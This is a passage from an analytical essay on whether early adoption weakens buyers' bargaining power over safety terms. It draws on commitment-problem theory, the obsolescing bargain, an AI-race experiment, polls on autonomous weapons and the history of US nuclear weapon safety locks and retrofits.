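If the supplier cannot bind itself in advance, the hospital should not believe a promise to agree on the auditors next year in return for adopting now. By next year the supplier can refuse the auditors or charge nearly 40 for them, and either way the system will be worth little more than 60 to the hospital. Unless the supplier cuts its initial price enough, the hospital does better to take the rival at 80. Both sides then lose, because the hospital would have preferred the first system with auditors and the supplier could have made that sale at a cost of 10.

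Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used this problem to explain why states fight wars that leave both of them worse off. A rising state can promise to be moderate, but once it is stronger it will have reason to ask for more. Fearon argues that its rival may therefore attack while it still can, even if it doesn't fear being attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing strength. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made Berlin more willing to risk a war, not that it produced the war by itself.

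Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for such breakdowns. Bargaining fails when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what each side could secure on its own. Take two patient states in a dispute over territory. If war destroys a fraction D of the territory's value, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to grow by s, the declining state prefers to fight now if

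s(1 − D) > D.

If war would destroy a fifth of the value, the threshold is 0.25. An expected rise in the rival's chances from 40% to 70% leads to war, but a rise to 60% does not.

Fearon also considers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, which is closer to the case of adoption. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A buyer that gives way on the starting date makes a concession similar to the one Finland refused, because it gives up the leverage it would have used to bargain over everything else.

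Concessions of this kind do not always lead to a fight. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's in which each small concession shifts power only slightly. The stronger side demands exactly as much as the other will yield, and the other keeps conceding because resistance is never worthwhile. A breakdown requires a sudden jump in power, such as one caused by the loss of a mountain pass. A ministry that moves one office at a time to a new system may likewise never find it worthwhile to stop and insist on safety terms. Years without an open dispute are therefore weak evidence that the terms are holding, since the model also predicts no dispute when a buyer is steadily giving them up.

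The analogy with war is limited because Fearon's states have no court above them, whereas a hospital can write audits into its contract and sue if they are refused. The commitment problem should be worst where enforcement is weakest: between states, against a government that can change the law, or when the parties have only agreed to settle monitoring later. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states racing towards superhuman AI and concludes that the risk of a pre-emptive war is significant.

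Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let their rivals make compensating gains. In contracts, a supplier can do something similar by keeping the customer's data in a format that competitors can read. This lowers the customer's switching cost, which makes the supplier's promise to negotiate later easier to believe.

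### When the investor becomes the hostage

The seller can also lose power by sinking an investment, as the buyer does in the hospital example. Raymond Vernon described such a case in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), which Eden (2000) reviews in *The realist adjusts the sails*. A mining company that can choose among several countries can demand generous terms from each. Once it has dug the mine, it cannot move it, and the government can raise its taxes or seize the property. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

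The wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s seemed to confirm that firms lose bargaining power once their capital is sunk, but even then sunk capital alone did not determine how much a firm recovered. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) compares two American copper companies that Chile nationalised. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside Chile, recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing.

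The pattern is much weaker outside mining and oil. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Relative bargaining power explained the terms they got, but he found no inherent tendency for power to shift towards the host state. Eden and colleagues report that in Mexican car-making, power shifted towards the foreign companies. The government was strongest at the start, when the companies wanted access to its market. The companies grew stronger once they had close ties with local suppliers and dealers, and the promise of further technology kept the government interested.

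An AI developer that sells access to its model over the internet resembles the car companies more than Vernon's mine owner. It sinks little capital in any one customer, and the prospect of a better model next year gives customers a reason to stay. A developer that builds a secure data centre for a single ministry is closer to the mine owner, so early adoption may strengthen the ministry's bargaining position if it wants inspections.

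Law can also make the first bargain hard to change. In *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain*, Sauvant and Wells argue that investment treaties now protect foreign companies from renegotiation, so governments must get the original contract right and provide in it for future events. A state that signs first and hopes to add safety terms later may have given up the power to add them.

### Learning before control

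All this favours settling terms early, but that is when the parties know least about what to ask for. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can still change a new technology easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive.

Defenders of fast adoption can use half of this dilemma to argue against waiting. If people discover harms mainly through use, the hospital learns almost nothing about them by waiting a year, and it forgoes the improvements that Arthur's model attributes to adoption. A safety term written before the harms are known may guard against the wrong danger. On this view, the hospital should adopt first, watch what goes wrong and then negotiate using that evidence.

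That works only if the hospital can still negotiate, which depends on its switching cost, not the date. Suppose it tries the software on one ward, keeps its old procedure running elsewhere, and has a switching cost of 5 instead of 50. Its threshold is then 25, so it can still credibly threaten to leave over an audit term worth 40. It will also know more about what the auditors should look for. Collingridge favoured technologies and decisions that are easy to correct when they turn out to be mistaken.

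Small trials also have weaknesses. If a fault harms one patient in a thousand, a trial with 500 patients has about a 61% chance of showing no harm at all. Some dangers appear only at scale, such as shared software failing at every hospital in a region on the same night. Trials also tend to grow. If each extension raises the switching cost a little, the hospital can end up in the same position as Powell's slowly retreating state without having decided to. A reversible trial therefore needs a fixed point at which the hospital must either agree on terms or stop, and someone must keep the old procedure working until then.

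### Who loses less by leaving

These theories predict that power goes to whoever loses less by leaving or holding out, so adoption need not weaken the side that wants safety. In a simple model by Rasmusen, the party with the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. A supplier that comes to depend on one large customer may therefore have to accept inspections it would have refused when the contract was small.

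Negotiators' statements about their willingness to leave are poor evidence of whether they would. Fearon shows that when bluffing carries no penalty, a party does best to make whatever claim gets it the best deal, so the other side learns nothing from the claim. Facts that are hard to fake give an outside observer better evidence.

| Fact | Favours the buyer | Favours the supplier |
|---|---|---|
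| Rival suppliers | Several could do the work and would accept the buyer's terms | None could, or all refuse the same terms |
| Switching cost | Staff have kept another system in working order | Data, training and software fit only one product |
| Deadlines | The supplier needs the sale before its money runs out | The buyer must have the system running by a fixed date |
| Coercive powers | The buyer is a state that can compel supply | Courts or treaties protect the supplier from changed terms |

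Some evidence from outside AI suggests that the number of rivals affects bargaining power. Fagre and Wells (1982), in *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments*, found that competition from other multinationals appeared to affect how much of a local subsidiary a foreign company could own. But the number of suppliers alone doesn't determine a buyer's bargaining power over safety terms. If three suppliers all refuse audits, a buyer who wants an audit has no better alternative than if only one of them existed.

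Coercive powers are the hardest to fit into the hospital example because they can remove the option of leaving. A defence ministry that depends on one model and faces a deadline is in a weak position to refuse a supplier's usage restriction, but it may have the legal power to make the supplier keep working. Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is a test of this combination. A regulator with the power to order a withdrawal can impose a safety term that neither buyer nor supplier wants. But it must be willing to switch off a system that hospitals or soldiers rely on, and the more they rely on it, the less credible the order becomes.

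## Experiments and surveys on fear of falling behind

Most race models assume that competitors calculate their best move, but real people may be more careful or more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this by paying volunteers to race against each other in a simple online game. Survey researchers have also studied whether people who oppose a weapon change their minds when a rival is building it.

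### A race for two pounds

In the game, each participant ran a technology company and competed against one other. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race should last nine rounds. Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2. In a tie, each player got half.

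Unsafe also earned more points in every round, whatever the rival did:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% cap, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk. Only the winner could suffer a setback, but if the race was tied, either player could.

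Under these rules, a player can give up many points by staying safe. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who does the same will tie and earn 59 points. A single Unsafe choice is enough to win outright and carries only a 10% risk even under the 90% cap, so it raises the player's expected earnings to about 99 points. But if both players always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 61 points under the 10% cap, 27 under the 60% cap and 7 under the 90% cap. Under the two higher caps, then, both players would do better if both were careful, but each gains by being slightly less careful than the other. The teams in the race models face the same problem.

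Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and 340 of them finished. The main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 people, of whom 44% were South African and 11% Polish. Everyone who finished received £2 and a bonus of up to £5.

Before collecting data, the researchers preregistered two predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but players chose it about 56% of the time under both. They also expected players' willingness to take risks with money to influence how often they chose Unsafe. Before the race, each player had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a coin toss between a very small sum and a large one, but these picks did not predict how they raced.

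After seeing the first results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% cap. Players under this cap chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than under the other two caps in a simple comparison. People may therefore respond to risk when the difference is large enough. However, the three groups played at different times and differed in composition. South Africans made up 69% of the players under the 10% cap, but only 23% under the 60% cap. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the cap has no significant effect.

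### Does falling behind make players reckless?

Because neither prediction held, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how players' choices depended on what had already happened in the race. These analyses were exploratory, so their results are more likely to be due to chance than those of a test planned in advance.

The clearest result is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival's last move was Unsafe. In the two fullest regressions, the coefficient for the rival's Unsafe choice is about 0.6, which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after the rival did.

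Even this result weakens in the regression that the researchers preregistered to test attitudes to risk, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses significance at the 0.05 level (p = 0.057). Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect consistently reckless pairs rather than responses to the latest move. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these coefficients isolates a cause, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

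The paper's title makes a bolder claim, that falling behind "drives" unsafe development. The evidence for it is that players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often. This effect is significant in one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113), and the two differ only in whether they control for the player's first choice in the race. The coefficient applies only to rounds that followed a Safe choice by both players. Adding the paper's other coefficients to it gives the effect in other rounds. The figures below come from the regression in which the effect is significant.

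| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead, so the four figures are not all negative, as they would be if falling behind made players reckless in general. The simpler regressions, which estimate one effect for all situations, also give a positive figure, though it is not significant. The title therefore claims more than the data show. It would be safer to say that players tended to copy their rivals.

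Where lagging players chose Unsafe more often, fear may not have been the reason. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and earn 1.4 more points in each round. A player who had given up could therefore make the same choice as one who was desperate to catch up.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy successful strategies from one another, and it reproduces the broad pattern across the three caps. But the best-fitting version assumes a lot of random behaviour. A player comparing two strategies switches to one that earns 40 points more only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Copying a rival's last move could therefore produce results like these, but such a loose fit is little evidence that it did.

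The experiment also cannot measure how much recklessness competition causes, because every player had a rival and the same prize. Measuring adoption pressure would require a comparison group whose players develop the technology without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the danger, which fell only on the player who took the risk. In most race models a disaster ruins everyone, so each competitor has less reason to avoid it than if it alone bore the loss.

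The participants were individuals who had two minutes for each decision and a few pounds at stake. Their behaviour is some evidence of how people react to a competitor when little depends on the result. A company board has months to decide, lawyers to advise it and much more to lose, which could make it more cautious than the participants or more afraid of losing.

### When a rival has the weapon

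Early research on public attitudes to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, found them unpopular. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter described a survey she ran in 2013. It found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed such weapons, and that people who were unsure leaned towards precaution.

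Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, then tested how firm this opposition was by giving people different descriptions of autonomous weapons (Horowitz 2016, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*). For example, some read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others read that they were not. Most people who read no such description opposed the weapons, as in Carpenter's survey, but support rose when a description made the weapons seem more necessary. Horowitz used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, rather than a cross-section of the public.

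Horowitz concluded that opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes him as saying that moral qualms "go away" when adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology.

Carpenter objected that Horowitz had asked people to think only about short-term military necessity, and so to switch off their consciences while they answered. Her objection also applies to survey questions about rivals, because a question that mentions only a rival's weapon gives people a reason to want one without reminding them of civilian deaths or an arms race. Horowitz had already argued, in the post she was replying to, that politicians frame the issue in real debates too, so a survey that does the same shows how opinion might move.

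Two American polls suggest how far the fear of falling behind shifts public opinion. In the earlier one, Brookings asked adult internet users about AI for warfare. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports Gallup's 2025 findings on AI-enabled autonomous weapons.

| Poll | Support, no rival mentioned | Support if others are developing them | Opposition, no rival mentioned | Opposition if others are developing them |
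|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | 30% | 45% | 39% | 25% |
| Gallup | 39% | 53% | 48% | 32% |

In both polls, support is about 15 percentage points higher when the question mentions a rival. According to Axios's *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), the share of Gallup's 3,128 respondents who strongly supported AI weapons also rose, from 12% to 25%. The headline mentions China, but the question concerned other countries in general.

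When people answer both versions of a question, they can see what has changed, and some may adjust their answer because they think they are expected to. An experiment avoids this by giving each person only one version, chosen at random. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, ran an experiment in a survey of 2,500 Americans and found that news of other countries developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for these weapons.

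News of other countries' weapons made people want one too, whether those countries were rivals or allies. Fear of a rival's lead cannot easily explain the response to allies. People may take an ally's decision as a sign that the weapon works or has become acceptable, which is closer to imitation. A government that cites a rival to justify early adoption may therefore be relying partly on a response that has little to do with the rival.

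Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that described the opponent as either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The identity of the opponent had no significant effect on support for using autonomous weapons, while information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries. The finding about opponents does not contradict the American results, because an aggressive state need not have autonomous weapons of its own, but it suggests that a more threatening opponent is not enough by itself to change people's minds.

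### Support for weapons and support for limits

These findings do not show that people who fear a rival want fewer safety terms. DiGiuseppe and colleagues tested a similar question and found that competition from other countries made participants keener on the weapon but did not change their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

Other polls fit this result. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% of Americans want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% would put speed first. In the same poll, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, which means many respondents must hold both views. Nearly three-quarters wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release.

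The question about safety rules did not specify which rules the government would keep, or how far behind the country might fall. A University of Maryland survey addressed the risk of falling behind more directly. It presented arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, including the argument that enemies could gain the upper hand if the United States and its allies restrained themselves. Between 60% and 64% of respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74% still favoured working towards it, with an international agency to enforce it.

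People can hold both views without contradiction. An enforced treaty would also restrain the enemy, so the same person may support it but reject a ban that binds only their own country. Fear of falling behind should therefore weaken safety terms that one country or company accepts alone, such as a usage restriction in a single supplier's contract, more than it weakens terms that bind everyone.

The polls about rivals asked whether to build a weapon, not whether to test it first, so they do not show public support for skipping testing, though an official who wants to skip it could still cite them that way. Respondents also answer without having to fund the weapon, explain a delay to a general or live with a treaty that the other side breaks.

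### Military AI in nine countries

Most of these surveys concern autonomous weapons, which are a small part of what armed forces do with AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers a wider range of uses. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for the study in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in January 2026, just before the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department became public.

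Respondents rated six uses from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The mildest were analysing satellite images to find supply routes and recommending safe evacuation routes. The most extreme was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. This was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. People were more comfortable with AI that suggests targets or options for an attack and leaves the decision to a human. The public in these countries therefore accepts most military AI but is most reluctant to remove human control over killing.

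The best predictor of support for military AI was the belief that AI benefits society in general. Each one-point increase in this belief was associated with a 0.45-point increase in support, compared with 0.17 points for willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to the average rating of all six uses, but it clearly predicted a lower rating for the fully autonomous system.

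People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more in favour of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. They suggest that this may reflect a security dilemma, in which people want a dangerous technology for their own side because they expect the other side to have it. They also suggest that people who think AI is important may simply give high scores to both its risks and its uses. The survey asked everyone the same questions once and did not vary whether rivals had the technology, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

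Some other results fit poorly with fear as the main explanation. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were only slightly more supportive of military AI. Moving from complete trust to complete distrust would raise support by about 0.3 points or less on the seven-point scale. Distrust of China made no clear difference anywhere, even in Taiwan. People with more confidence in the international order were more supportive of military AI, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to see less need for it.

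The survey measured the opinions of the public, but officials decide which military AI to buy. They may follow public opinion, ignore it or try to change it, and Jungherr and colleagues leave open whether policymakers treat it as a constraint. The survey suggests that a minister who insisted on human approval for lethal force would have public support. It gives less reason to expect public pressure for safety terms on planning or intelligence software, where people have fewer objections.

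### Games in which players can negotiate

Simulation games more closely resemble the decisions of governments and companies, because players take on those roles and can make deals with one another. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a simulation of possible AI futures, played over four years. They report that races were destabilising and that cooperation between states was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but often had trouble making them robust.

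That pattern resembles the commitment problem in the bargaining models, where the parties want a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. The games are weaker evidence than an experiment, because the lessons come from the facilitators' own experience of running them and no comparison group played without a race. The designers also decide how dangerous AI is and what cooperation can achieve, so a finding that cooperation prevents catastrophe may partly reflect the rules. The games are more useful for showing which problems people have when they try to write an agreement.

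Each player in Fernández Domingos and Han's game saw the other's past choices and current risk, but the two could not make agreements. Neither could offer to stay safe in return for the same promise, or pay for an inspection. The researchers suggest adding commitments, monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown to later versions of the game. These additions would show whether players can stop copying each other's Unsafe choices once they can enforce restraint.

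To test whether early adoption weakens bargaining, experimenters would need a game between a buyer and a supplier instead of two racing developers. Half the buyers could negotiate over an audit before they start using a product, while the other half would have to start using it first and face a cost for switching afterwards. If the hold-up argument is right, the second group will pay more for the audit or go without it.

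## Weapons deployed before their safety and arms-control terms were settled

There are no experiments on this question, but the US armed forces have several times put a weapon into service while others were still arguing over its safety or limits. Nuclear warheads give the best evidence, because the engineers who wanted changes recorded what they asked for and who refused, and they sometimes got their way. The same question arises over a treaty in the case of multiple-warhead missiles, and over testing in the case of the national missile defence system.

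### What can go wrong with a nuclear weapon

The first American nuclear bombs kept their nuclear material in a separate capsule, which the crew inserted at the last moment, often in flight. When a bomber crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, its bomb could not have caused a nuclear explosion because the capsule was not inside it. Plummer and Greenwood, in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, write that this practice ended because of fear that a surprise attack would leave no time to insert the capsule. The services wanted weapons ready for immediate use, so they gave up the surest protection against an accidental nuclear explosion. Both authors worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

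In a ready-to-use nuclear weapon, chemical high explosive surrounds a plutonium core. If the explosive detonates evenly on all sides, it squeezes the core and starts a nuclear explosion. A crash is more likely to detonate it at a single point, and a weapon is one-point safe if such a detonation releases almost no nuclear energy. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee report by an expert panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, reproduces the Pentagon's 1968 limit, which requires that the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT not exceed one in a million after a detonation at any one point. The weapon's design must meet this limit without relying on a separate safety device.

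A one-point-safe weapon can still scatter plutonium if its chemical explosive goes off. Insensitive high explosive makes that much less likely, because it needs an impact at about 1,200 miles an hour to detonate, while conventional explosive can detonate at about 100. But insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds of the energy, pound for pound, so a warhead that uses it must be heavier or less powerful.

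An accident can send stray current to the detonators. Early weapons relied on switches that ran on the aircraft's ordinary 28-volt supply, and engineers assumed that a fire would melt the soldered joints and break the circuit. Plummer and Greenwood say that such assumptions had no technical basis and that some were badly misleading. Sandia National Laboratories counted 25 safety switches that operated by mistake between 1961 and 1981 because of faulty equipment or human error.

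Sandia developed a better system in 1972. Two "strong links" keep the firing circuit open until each receives its own complicated signal, which an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link", such as a capacitor that melts early in a fire, disables the weapon before the strong links can fail.

Unlike these devices, which guard against accidents, a permissive action link is a coded lock that stops whoever has the weapon from arming it without a code from higher command. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) explains why Sandia kept locks and accident devices separate. For safety, the circuit should close as late as possible, after the crew has committed the weapon to its target, but a lock should open as soon as the order arrives so that the weapon is ready. Stevens was a Sandia engineer who spent much of his career arguing for the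 accident devices, so his history is detailed but partisan.

### Locks for the weapons in Europe

Resistance began with simpler devices. In 1959 Sandia set out to equip all nuclear warheads bound for Europe with sensors that would prevent arming until they detected the conditions of real flight. Stevens recalls that Sandia's own weapon teams resented having to add them, and that some team leaders disliked explaining to officers why a finished design needed a safety change. The sensors' nickname, "goofproofers", added to the resistance. Stevens heard that a Sandia manager was bluntly told that the Air Force had no "goof-off" personnel.

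The lock grew out of the same work. Soldiers placed demolition charges by hand, so there was no flight for a sensor to detect. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that closed only when it received a series of pulses from outside, and in 1960 his colleagues described it to Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. That December, Agnew visited NATO bases with members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee was worried about who really had custody of the American weapons there, and Agnew saw that the switch could help.

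In 1961 three high-level defence committees studied the question, and some of their work concluded that guarding the weapons was enough. The armed services also insisted on changing the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link. Stevens considers this a subtle but critical change, made during an argument over civilian and military control.

Unlike the engineers, President John F. Kennedy could stop the supply of weapons. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans to install the locks were under way.

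In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave him five options, from locking only the Jupiter missiles and the allied aircraft on alert to locking every weapon in the European theatre. Wiesner thought the locks were simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable. He answered the objection that they might delay a weapon's use by saying that headquarters could release the combinations to the American custodians in an emergency, and the weapons would then be as ready as before.

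On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the widest option, which Wiesner expected to take until August 1964. Stevens puts the extra cost at $23 million. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* put the programme ahead of other work.

Kennedy therefore imposed a safety term on weapons already in the field and planned to have it in force in just over two years. This was easier than most retrofits because the locks were cheap, they did not reduce a weapon's range or power, and the allies were still waiting for more weapons. The services resisted longer where foreign custody was not an issue. In *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), the Department of Defense put off a decision on locks for missiles based in the United States until a feasibility study was ready. In 1990 Drell's panel found that a submarine crew could still physically launch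 its missiles without a code from outside.

### The campaign for retrofits

No president pushed to protect older bombs against accidents. In 1973 Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development and reviewed aircraft bombs, using what the laboratory had learned about fire and crushing. He wanted to add strong and weak links to four older types. His first opponents were colleagues. At a meeting in February 1974, two Sandia vice presidents argued that a retrofit would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research.

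In November 1974 another vice president, Glenn Fowler, put the proposal in writing to the general who ran the government's nuclear weapons programme. He asked for a ten-year programme to retire or retrofit seven types of weapon and replace four others. Until then, he wanted the government to tell the secretary of defense about the risk, and to keep these bombs off alert aircraft unless national security absolutely required it.

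Stevens describes the response as mostly delay, through demands for detailed safety studies of each weapon. He also praises the quality of those studies, so they were not just an excuse. Sandia's engineers made their case by displaying burned circuit boards and other damaged parts, and by 1990 they had briefed about 5,000 people.

A second attempt began in 1977, when Richard Brodie of Sandia drew up a schedule of retirements, retrofits and replacements that the weapons factories could manage. In March 1979 the Defense Department endorsed the goal but said it preferred replacement and would consider retrofits only if they did not interfere with producing new weapons. It accepted two of the proposed retrofits, asked for more studies of ten weapon systems and wanted to exclude 17 others. In the end, only three hardware retrofits went ahead. According to Stevens, changes in deployment and early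 retirements eventually achieved the programme's aims for some weapons.

The department's argument was reasonable, since engineers can build a new weapon around its safety devices, and factory time spent on an old bomb may delay a safer one. But the old bombs stay dangerous for longer if the new ones are late or never arrive. The B77, which was designed to include the new safety system, was cancelled in December 1977 because it cost too much. Another weapons laboratory blamed the safety system for the cost, but later reviews attributed it to the many other new technologies in the bomb.

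A new safety device was also of little use if the crew had to bypass it. The B61-5 bomb, which entered service in 1977, was the first with strong links. But some of the aircraft that carried it in Europe were ageing F-4 fighters, which could not send one of the required signals in flight, so the Air Force had asked for a bypass switch on the bomb's casing. It planned to leave one of the two strong links bypassed while an aircraft stood on alert. Sandia objected that F-4s had recently had electrical faults of the kind the device was meant to stop. A joint review at an air base in West Germany nevertheless recommended approval, and Stevens thinks Sandia did not pursue the matter partly because F-4s would soon stop flying this mission.

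Safety reviewers did better with Safeguard, a system of nuclear-armed missiles designed to shoot down other missiles. In May 1972 the Army's own safety committee, advised by Sandia, found that the electronics connecting the missile to its warhead did not meet the safety standard. Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who had issued the one-in-a-million limit, rejected the Army's defence of the electronics and ordered a special assessment in the 18 months left before deployment.

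The assessment showed that a single electrical fault could set off the launch circuits of one of the missiles, and the designers corrected it. Some other problems would have taken too long to fix before the deadline, so the Army left its crews to manage those dangers and forbade them to connect the warhead until they were about to lower the missile into its silo.

Safety reviewers could still win changes after a weapon was deployed, as happened with the Polaris submarine missile. During a safety review of the deployed missile in 1970, a representative of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the warheads, argued that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the launch circuits. His military colleagues on the review withdrew their support after the Navy proposed some quick changes. He kept objecting alone, his agency took the matter to Walske, and the Navy eventually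 had to make changes across the fleet that cost millions of dollars. The engineers who wanted to retrofit old bombs never found an official who would use the same power to require their changes.

### The Drell panel and the W88

By 1990 the results were very uneven.

| Safety measure | Who could insist on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coded locks in Europe | The president, who had stopped further deployments | Ordered in 1962, with completion expected in 1964 |
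| Safeguard's launch circuits | A senior Pentagon official, before deployment | Corrected or worked around in the last 18 months |
| Strong and weak links | The Defense Department, which preferred to replace old weapons | Developed in 1972, and in 52% of the stockpile by 1990 |
| Insensitive high explosive | The Defense and Energy departments, which allowed exceptions for performance | Introduced in 1979, and in 25% of the stockpile by 1990 |

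An official review in 1985 called it "distressing" that engineers had identified ways to make the stockpile safer in 1973 but the government did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. A House Armed Services Committee panel found that the stockpile improvement programme, which had a limited budget, had put the production of new weapons first. Official policy called for the greatest safety "consistent with operational requirements", and the armed services defined those requirements.

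The worst delay involved the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. Its warhead had no strong links, and from 1974 people repeatedly warned internally that a fire on the aircraft might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. Those warnings failed for 16 years to get the missile removed. Public disclosure of the danger then led the Air Force to take it off alert bombers within months, in June 1990.

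The panel also explained why the warnings had so little effect. The service that would use a weapon chaired the group that reviewed its safety, and most of the group's members reported to that service, so an officer who objected might damage his career. The Energy Department shared responsibility for safety, but its most senior nuclear weapons post had been without a permanent holder for more than three years. The panel recommended independent "red teams" to look for faults, with direct access to the two secretaries if a dispute could not be settled lower down. It also wanted those who said a weapon was safe to bear the burden of proof.

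The hardest case was the W88, a new warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. In 1983 the government chose conventional explosive for the W88 so that a missile could carry eight of them at full range. The warheads sit in a ring around the missile's third-stage motor, which burns a propellant that can detonate. If sailors dropped a missile while loading it, the motor might explode and set off the explosive in the warheads.

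Using insensitive explosive would have required carrying seven warheads instead of eight, reducing the range by perhaps 10%, or modestly reducing each warhead's power. A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4%. The officials who made the choice thought the safety gain was too small to matter, since the Navy handles its missiles in isolated places.

By 1990, faster computers had let designers simulate accidents in three dimensions, and the results showed that some warheads in the stockpile were more likely to cause an accidental nuclear explosion than they had believed. The government had also built few W88s, and the factory that made their cores had shut down, which made it a relatively good time for a redesign. The panel asked for an urgent review of the costs and benefits of a redesign, but did not recommend one outright. Dick Cheney, the secretary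 of defense, had already defended the W88 as safe "when properly and safely deployed", according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), and the Navy kept the design.

The W88 is poor evidence against early deployment, because officials chose its explosive years before the warhead entered service. Settling a safety term early does not help when the people deciding have little interest in it, and these officials preferred performance even though they knew about the safer explosive and could still have chosen it.

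The services could also cite their safety record. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a report to Congress, Kidder called it "remarkably good", and no American weapon had ever exploded with a nuclear yield by accident. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, two of which, in Spain and Greenland, spread radioactive material widely. But 32 accidents are too few to show that the weapons met the official limit, which was a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion for a warhead in an accident. Even if each accident had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none of the 32 would cause one.

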